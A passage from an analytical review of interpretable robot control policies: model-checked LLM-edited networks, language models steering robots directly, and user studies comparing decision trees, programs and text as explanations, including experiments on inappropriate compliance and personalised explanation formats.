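A program called a model checker then calculates the probability that the policy meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal without a collision. It takes into account every situation the policy can lead to, whereas a simulation would sample only some of them. In all 18 runs on three small environments, the first network reached the best probability any policy could achieve.

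In a separate test, the requirement concerned a fuel reserve. After the language model edited one network's weights to match a set of optimal actions, the network agreed with 98.4% of them but violated the requirement. The checker caught the violation, which someone reading the policy or looking only at its score could easily have missed, and the language model repaired it in one round.

The drawback is that an expert has to describe the environment and the requirement in formal languages. The network isn't readable either, although the language model adds a short note on what the network is meant to do. A user would get a guarantee about one stated requirement and little insight into everything else.

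### Language models that control the robot themselves

The more radical alternative is to have the language model control the robot directly, with no separate policy. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then scored on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

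Progress is fast. Language models now hold the top two places in the index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control.

A test by the data company Toloka suggests that a fixed list of actions can hold a strong model back. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a two-armed robot when it worked from camera images and chose the movements itself. When it had to pick from predefined movements described in text, it succeeded only 25% of the time, on an easier test. This is one vendor's result on one robot, and Salfity and colleagues did well with a fixed list, so performance probably depends heavily on how well the listed actions suit the task.

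Direct control does leave files that a person could read. When they moved from practice to scoring, the models in Artificial Analysis' test kept the notes and code they had written. But these files only help a model that will still decide what to do when it sees the next scene, so they don't determine its behaviour the way a tree does.

Many models also write out their reasoning as they act, but this is of limited help. Berman and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 steering a real four-legged robot with a crosshair drawn on its camera image. The model identified a small bin, wrote that it was left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot straight into it, dragging the bin along for a couple of metres. Anyone following the text could see the mistake as it happened, but there was no rule about obstacles to read and correct beforehand.

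Speed is another reason to keep a written policy. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested in mid-2026 produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. A decision tree or a short program can easily produce 83 commands a second.

### What would change if someone built the system today

The specially trained translator is the easiest part to replace. HAN2Tree needed a custom dataset for each simulation, whereas a general model can work from a list of the robot's skills. It is still unclear whether a general model would handle long descriptions by lay people as well as HAN2Tree. Running a current model on the original taxi and highway texts would test this.

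A model that writes code could replace the fixed list of predicates with tests it writes itself. It could give the taxi user a test for a ten-minute delay, for example, as long as the software measures delays. But the fixed list lets the robot's software reject an impossible step before anything moves, and somebody would have to check the code for each new test. A sensible compromise would be to let the model propose new tests and have the designers approve them.

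Repeatedly rewriting a policy is now a serious alternative to training a soft tree with gradients, and it keeps the policy readable throughout. The conflict between reward and instruction remains, because Hu and colleagues' search also keeps whichever programs score best.

Policies that users can read remain useful even as language models improve. A language model can describe a robot's behaviour fluently, but the user has to trust that the description matches whatever produces the actions. With a discretised tree or a program, the robot runs the same rules that the user reads, so the rules explain its behaviour to any user who can follow them.

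## Do people understand the policy when it is explained to them?

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested whether 231 participants could predict a simulated car's behaviour from an explanation of its policy, and whether the explanation's format mattered. Participants predicted better with a decision tree but rated a simplified text as more useful. The journal version by Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, and chapter 5 of Tambwekar's dissertation give the same estimates with more statistical detail.

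### Predicting the car's next move

The policy was one of the crowdworkers' full-sized highway trees, with seven tests. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't mention training it further, so participants apparently read the rules as a person had written them, without changes from reinforcement learning.

Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a basic text generated from a template, a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same complete set of rules.

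Participants first watched the car drive for a minute and then either reach a finish line or crash. The same policy produced both videos. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each one they chose the car's next moves from five options, including "none of the above", and said how confident they were. Next they answered the same four questions, this time with the explanation. A final questionnaire covered usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use. The session took 18 minutes on average and paid $4.

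The main score combines accuracy with confidence, which runs from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). Each right answer adds the person's confidence to a total, and each wrong answer subtracts it. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Suppose someone starts with two right answers at 0.6 and two wrong ones at 0.4, for a total of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With the explanation, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. Their score is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6.

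This score can rise without any new correct answers. If someone gets all four questions right both times but their confidence goes from 0.6 to 0.8, their score rises by 0.8. Tambwekar and Gombolay therefore also compared the number of correct answers.

### Better predictions with trees, better ratings for text

The table gives the main differences between formats, all statistically significant.

| Measure | Comparison | Estimated difference | Standard error |
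|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 4, with explanation | Tree minus simplified text | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| Correct answers out of 4, with explanation | Tree minus basic text | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Confidence-weighted score | Tree minus simplified text | 2.52 | 0.56 |
| Confidence-weighted score | Program minus simplified text | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Rated usefulness (transformed) | Simplified text minus tree | 29.1 | 12.5 |
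| Rated usefulness (transformed) | Simplified text minus program | 47.6 | 12.5 |

An advantage of more than one question in four is large. The usefulness figures are even larger numbers, but they aren't in questionnaire points because Tambwekar and Gombolay applied a Box-Cox transformation to the ratings. This raises each value to a power so that the data suit the statistical model better. With a power of 2, for example, the formula (y² − 1)/2 would turn ratings of 15 and 18 into 112 and 161.5, so a gap of 3 would become 49.5. Tambwekar and Gombolay don't give the power they used, so the estimates show which format people rated higher but not by how many points.

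The gap between liking a format and understanding it is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Tambwekar and Gombolay write that participants found text more usable than trees and programs. But they report a significant difference between text and trees only for simplified text, and only on the three questions about usefulness. On ease of use, participants rated the tree and both texts above the program. On intention to use, they rated simplified text above only the program. Each participant saw just one format, so nobody chose text over a tree.

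Trust did not differ significantly between formats. Participants who had seen the car reach the finish line had a better attitude towards it than those who had seen it crash, but they made no better use of the explanation. The crash may have reduced trust too. The 2023 version lists trust among the ratings that the video did not affect, whereas the later versions say the video appeared to be an important factor in trust. They draw no firm conclusion because the data didn't meet the assumptions of the test.

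Some of the comments help explain the ratings. One person called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first answer. A participant who used the tree said it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision. People who described themselves as visual learners did not do significantly better or worse with any format than people who preferred words.

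### Did the tree help people who can't program?

Only 46 of the 231 participants, about a dozen per format, reported any experience with computer science. Tambwekar and Gombolay still found that experience mattered. They report that people with little experience had "significantly improved relative prediction scores" with simplified text, compared with trees (an estimate of −2.16) and programs (−1.44).

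The estimates probably describe how much smaller the advantage of trees and programs was for inexperienced people. They don't necessarily mean that inexperienced people predicted better with text than with trees. In a model of this kind, the main difference applies to one reference group, and a second number adjusts it for everyone else. If the reference group was the experienced participants, trees beat simplified text by 2.52 points for them and by 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36 points for the rest, while programs had an advantage of 1.41 points for experienced participants and none for the others.

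Tambwekar and Gombolay don't say which group was the reference, so this is an inference, but the standard errors support it. With about 58 people per format, a standard error of 0.37 on a four-question test would mean that roughly half of them got everything right and the other half got everything wrong, which is hardly believable. An error of this size is much more plausible if the estimate describes a small subgroup.

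If the inference is correct, most of the evidence for trees comes from a few dozen people who knew some computer science, and the lay users Gombolay's group had in mind gained little from a tree compared with a well-written text. Publishing average scores for each format, separately for people with and without experience, would show whether it is.

The more experience people reported, the less text outscored programs on usefulness, attitude and ease of use. People rated their own experience on a four-point scale, which Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing with a short quiz in future.

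### What the experiment left out

Everyone answered the same four questions twice, and no group repeated them without an explanation, so some of any improvement may be due to practice. The formats can still be compared, since all the groups had the same practice, but the results don't show how much an explanation helped compared with none.

Four questions about one policy also cover only a small sample of what a car might do. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report from a seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) recommend analysing each question separately instead of adding up the scores, because some questions are harder to understand than others. If one of the four clips depended on a rule that is easy to find in a diagram, that clip could account for much of the tree's lead.

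The participants also had nothing at stake, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suspect that this is why the format had no effect on trust. More importantly for the language system, none of the participants had specified the policy they were reading. They predicted the next move of an unfamiliar car, which is a different task from comparing a tree with one's own instructions.

The experiment measured both what people thought of an explanation and what they could do with it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both in all such research. They argue that comparing the two shows whether people over- or underestimate their understanding, and so whether they are likely to rely on a system too much or too little. They also report that few researchers in the field have tried to replicate earlier results.

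### False security and the case for personal explanations

Tambwekar and Gombolay see the gap as a safety problem. They argue that an explanation unsuited to its reader can create "a false sense of security", because the person feels informed but still can't tell where the system might fail. That person might then follow the system when it is wrong, which researchers call inappropriate compliance.

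Their experiment only indirectly supports this. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the car, and the format did not significantly affect trust. Confidence ratings for wrong answers would have measured false security more directly, but Tambwekar and Gombolay combined them with the rest in the score.

To address the gap, they propose adapting explanations to the individual. An interface could recommend a format based on someone's background, and the person could then adjust it. Personalisation makes sense only if different people need different formats, so the case for it depends heavily on the result about computer science experience. The gap alone doesn't justify it, because if trees helped everyone predict better, it would make sense to show everyone a tree and perhaps make it more pleasant to read.

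### Catching bad advice

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues later tested inappropriate compliance directly. They put people in charge of navigation in a simulated self-driving car. At every junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained why. The advice was useful because the city had hidden roadblocks, but about 30% of it was wrong. Participants knew that a wrong suggestion would come with an irrelevant reason, such as the weather.

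The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a feature map, which is a picture of the scene with the supposedly important parts coloured in. The researchers prepared all of these by hand. Each explanation covered one decision, whereas the highway explanations covered the whole policy.

In the first study, 30 people each completed nine drives, three with each format. They ranked sentences first, feature maps second and trees last, and all the differences were significant (p < 0.001). They accepted bad advice significantly more often with feature maps than with sentences (p = 0.002). Silva and colleagues report no such difference between sentences and trees. Trees took longer to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row with them. Silva and colleagues think trees make it easier for people to work out what went wrong and correct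 their idea of how the assistant decides.

This seems to contradict the highway result, where people did well with the format they liked, but the tasks were very different. Predicting a car's behaviour from seven tests means finding the right path through them, and a diagram shows the paths. To catch the assistant's mistakes, participants only had to notice an irrelevant word, which is easy in a single sentence. Text may therefore be better when people are checking one decision, and a tree when they have to anticipate many.

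Favourite formats didn't match performance here either. For example, people who preferred feature maps didn't do best with them. In Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, an early report on 17 participants, five did best with a format other than language. The researchers took this as evidence that explanations need to be tailored to each person. But with only three drives per format, some people would do best with a different format by chance.

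### Choosing a format for each person

In their second study, Silva and colleagues built an assistant that chose the format at each junction. It recorded which formats a person had asked to see again and which had led to wrong turns. From these records it calculated two sets of probabilities for the three formats, one based on preference and one on performance. It then mixed them:

P(mixed) = λ · P(preference) + (1 − λ) · P(performance).

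The weight λ came from a neural network that predicted where the person would turn next. If it predicted a correct turn, λ was high and the person would probably get a format they liked. If it predicted a mistake, λ was low and the assistant favoured the format that had worked best for them.

Suppose feature maps have a probability of 0.7 based on someone's preferences but only 0.1 based on their performance. If the network predicts a correct turn with 90% confidence, λ is 0.9 and the chance of a feature map is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it predicts a wrong turn with 90% confidence, λ is 0.1 and the chance falls to 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

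Sixty people each used this mixed assistant and one of four alternatives. They accepted bad advice significantly less often with the mixed assistant than with one that followed only their preferences (p = 0.02) or one that picked formats at random (p = 0.03). They also took fewer unnecessary steps with the mixed assistant than with the preference-only one (p = 0.04).

People gave the preference-only assistant more positive feedback during the drives, but afterwards they tended to say that the mixed assistant had adapted to them better. Silva and colleagues conclude that participants cared more about reaching the destination than about getting the explanations they had asked for. This is a good reason not to rely on the feedback people give in the moment.

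The mixed method did not do significantly better than choosing by performance alone, or than giving everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues take the second result to mean that personalisation can match the best single format without a preliminary study to identify it. That may be true, but each comparison involved only about 15 people if the groups were equal, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. The assistant also had to know the correct turn to judge whether someone was about to make a mistake. Silva and colleagues suggest that this information could come from satellite navigation, but in practice an assistant that had it could simply recommend the correct turn.

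*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly when personalisation helps. Its tool, Modiste, learns from a person's errors which form of support to offer. In computational experiments, Modiste did better than giving everyone the same form of support for some profiles of expertise, and equally well where personalisation had nothing to add. How much personalisation would help with robot policies therefore depends on how much people differ in the formats they can use. Neither the highway study nor the driving studies measured this precisely.

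### Letting people choose for themselves

The last experiment in Tambwekar's dissertation returned to Risk, the board game from the strategy study, to test whether people should choose their own explanations. Whenever a player's move differed from what a rule-based expert program would have done, an assistant responded in one of five ways:

- It suggested another move, and the player could pick one of four types of explanation.
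- It suggested another move and chose the type of explanation itself, favouring types that had gone with good results in earlier tasks.
- It suggested another move and offered a diagram of the program's entire decision process.
- It suggested another move without an explanation.
- It said only that it would have done something else.

Each player got one version. After a training task and three tasks with help, players had to win a game within 15 turns without help, so the final task measured what they had learned rather than whether they could follow advice.

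Players who chose their explanations and players whose assistant chose for them both did significantly better on the final task than players who were told only that the assistant disagreed. This shows that the suggestions and explanations together helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions. The two personalised versions showed a larger improvement than the other three, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 when the player chose and p = 0.07 when the assistant did). Tambwekar writes that both "comprehensively improve" strategic planning, which is too strong for these results. The results also give no reason to favour the player's choice over the assistant's.

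Players could choose whether to look at explanations, and Tambwekar found that they quickly stopped doing so. People with more computer science experience viewed fewer, perhaps because they thought they could work out the game themselves. Players who did badly in the first two tasks, and so most needed help, viewed fewer than those who did well. The explanations may have helped the successful players, or success may have made them more willing to look at them.
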